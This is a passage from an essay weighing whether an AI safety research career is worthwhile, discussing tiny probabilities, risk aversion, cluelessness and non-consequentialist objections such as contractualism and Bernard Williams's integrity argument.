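Ignoring probabilities below 1 in 10,000 would rule out almost any individual research career, but not the work of a field that lowers the risk by a percentage point. Yetter-Chappell and Kosonen both use an asteroid example to illustrate this difference between individual and collective chances. Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone unless a missile hits it, and a billion people can each fire one missile with an independent 1 in a billion chance of hitting. If they all fire, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile hits. If they all ignore chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody fires and the asteroid kills everyone.

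Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, considers whether ignoring small chances defeats the case for reducing existential risk. She thinks the strongest argument that it does is that one person's contribution is so small. She replies that a sensible threshold for ignoring small chances must solve the asteroid problem, probably by taking other people's choices into account, and that such a threshold would not rule out contributing to a group that can make a real difference. If no threshold can solve the problem, she argues, that is a good reason to reject thresholds.

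One difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group. Pascal probably couldn't avoid the threshold by counting himself among everyone who pays muggers. Even if all 8 billion people alive paid a mugger, each with Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, the chance that anyone got the promised reward would be less than one in a million. The AI safety field has a much better chance of success by almost anyone's estimate.

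However, a group can pass the test even if each member contributes little. The group's chance of success is a reason not to round a member's contribution down to zero, but it can't replace an estimate of that member's marginal contribution.

### Two kinds of risk aversion

A person can take even tiny probabilities into account and still be averse to risk. They may be averse to risk in how the world turns out or in whether their own work makes a difference, and these two kinds of risk aversion can lead to opposite career choices.

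In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people give less weight to the better outcomes of a gamble. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a cautious person replaces the probability *p* of a good outcome with *p*². Humanity's 90% chance of survival then gets a weight of 0.81. Averting one microdoom raises this weight by 1.8 in a million instead of one in a million, so the research is worth 1.8 times as much to this person as to someone who is neutral about risk.

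Suppose the same person applies the rule to the difference they make themselves. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people gets a weight of one in a trillion, which makes it worth 0.008 lives instead of 8,000. Saving one child from malaria for certain would be worth 125 times as much.

Aversion to bad outcomes for the world doesn't always favour safety research. With this formula, averting one microdoom is worth less than its risk-neutral value if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%. If the worst outcome is a future full of suffering, a cautious person might also care more about preventing that than extinction.

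In the series introduced by *Causes and uncertainty*, Rethink Priorities questions whether people should maximise expected value, and whether doing so would put existential risk above every other cause. It later concluded that small changes in the kind or degree of risk aversion can change what a person should do.

People in danger have no reason to mind who saves them, which is one reason not to care about making the difference personally. *Better difference-making views* adds that this preference can lead to doing nothing, because almost any act might have bad side effects. The essay describes ways to repair the view, such as treating gains and losses more equally. Its defenders can also reply that it is reasonable not to want to spend forty years on work that will almost certainly achieve nothing. That wish is understandable for one's own life, but it gives a charity or a government a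 weaker reason to avoid work that is unlikely to succeed.

Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that good and bad luck tend to balance out over many choices, so all but the most risk-averse people would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This argument works well for a donor who makes hundreds of grants. But a person has few careers, and someone who took one-in-a-million chances all their life would probably never see one succeed.

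In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak argues that aversion to risk or to unknown probabilities can be a good reason to split donations among several charities. A career is harder to split, but a risk-averse safety researcher could give part of their salary to malaria charities.

### Does anyone know whether the effects are good?

Everything so far assumes that a person can tell which option has the better expected effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves examined the worry that nobody can. Helping someone across a road may delay a driver, change when the driver's children are conceived, and so change who is born over the following centuries. Greaves doesn't think such unforeseen effects are a serious problem, because there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad, and so they cancel out in expectation.

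She thinks other cases are harder. Malaria prevention may affect population growth, economic development and politics, and there are real arguments that some of these effects are good and others bad. The effects may not cancel out, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. AI safety research has the same problem, since it could reduce the risk from AI or increase it by speeding up AI development.

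The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni took the argument further in a 2025 series of essays. Judging an act by all its consequences requires some idea of what they might be, but many possibilities haven't occurred to anyone, and people understand others only vaguely. Someone planning for the long term in 1900, for example, couldn't have given a sensible probability to an AI takeover. DiGiovanni argues that the honest response is to use a range of values instead of one best guess, and that for the very long-run effects of our acts, the range will include both positive and negative totals.

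For example, a student might think that a career's full effect is worth anywhere from −2 to +3 microdooms. The midpoint is +0.5, but DiGiovanni would say that the evidence doesn't justify choosing it. Finding another benefit worth 0.5 microdooms would shift the range to −1.5 to +3.5, which still includes negative values. On this view, the career is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as doing something else. The same applies to malaria donations, so cluelessness doesn't favour the safer-looking option.

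The usual reply is that preventing extinction is an unusually clear case. Extinction kills everyone and is permanent, so its effects don't fade or get lost among other events. People also have to choose something, and a best guess based on weak evidence may be better than no guess. Defenders of precise probabilities also argue that any workable rule for using a range of probabilities amounts in practice to picking one number from it.

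The reply is strong for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since nearly all of them would be better off if humanity avoided extinction. It is weaker for someone who counts all future lives, because they also have to judge whether those lives will be good and what might exist if humanity disappeared. Even if preventing extinction is clearly good, a student still needs evidence that a particular safety research project makes extinction less likely.

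### Objections that don't depend on the numbers

Some people would reject using expected value to choose a career even if every probability were known. Rethink Priorities' *The CURVE Sequence* points out that some plausible moral theories don't use it. Under contractualism, for example, a choice must be justifiable to each person it affects. In a common version, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much the choice improves their own prospects, and many weak claims don't add up to outweigh a strong one.

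Averting one microdoom lowers each living person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a million. If we compare claims one person at a time, a child whose chance of dying falls by 1 in 1,000 with a bed net has a claim 1,000 times as strong as anyone's claim to the research. People who might never exist may have no claim at all. The best reply is that the number of people affected surely matters at some point. If 8 billion people each face a small risk, refusing to add up their claims could mean letting thousands die to protect one person.

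A related view is that people owe more to those alive now, and especially to those close to them, than to strangers in the distant future. A comment on *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* objects that the same reasoning would excuse people from caring about distant countries. This is a good answer to anyone who says distant people don't matter, but not to a parent who agrees that they matter and still puts a child first, or to someone who thinks rich countries owe the poor compensation for past wrongs.

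Other critics object that expected value demands too much. If a person must always choose the career that does the most good, their own happiness hardly counts. Some philosophers would let people give extra weight to their own interests, but the benefits in these estimates can be large enough to exceed any fixed weight. Someone who counts their own life as much as 1,000 strangers' lives would still have to sacrifice it to avert one microdoom, which saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Limiting what morality demands therefore requires a cap on how much a person must sacrifice. Defenders of the estimates can accept such a cap, because calculating which career does the most good doesn't imply that anyone has a duty to choose it. They can also point out that miserable researchers tend to quit or do poor work, which lowers the expected value of pushing people into the field.

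The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a deeper objection in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. George is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will do the work faster. If only consequences count, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning wrongly treated George's deepest commitments as one more quantity to trade away. A safety researcher who opposes building powerful AI is in a similar position when an AI company offers them a job that would otherwise go to someone who cares less about safety.

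The best reply for expected value is that other people could die because George refuses, and they might reasonably ask why his integrity matters more than their lives. Williams could answer that George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he isn't responsible for the other chemist's. Someone who agrees with Williams can still use an estimate to choose among the jobs they would be willing to do.
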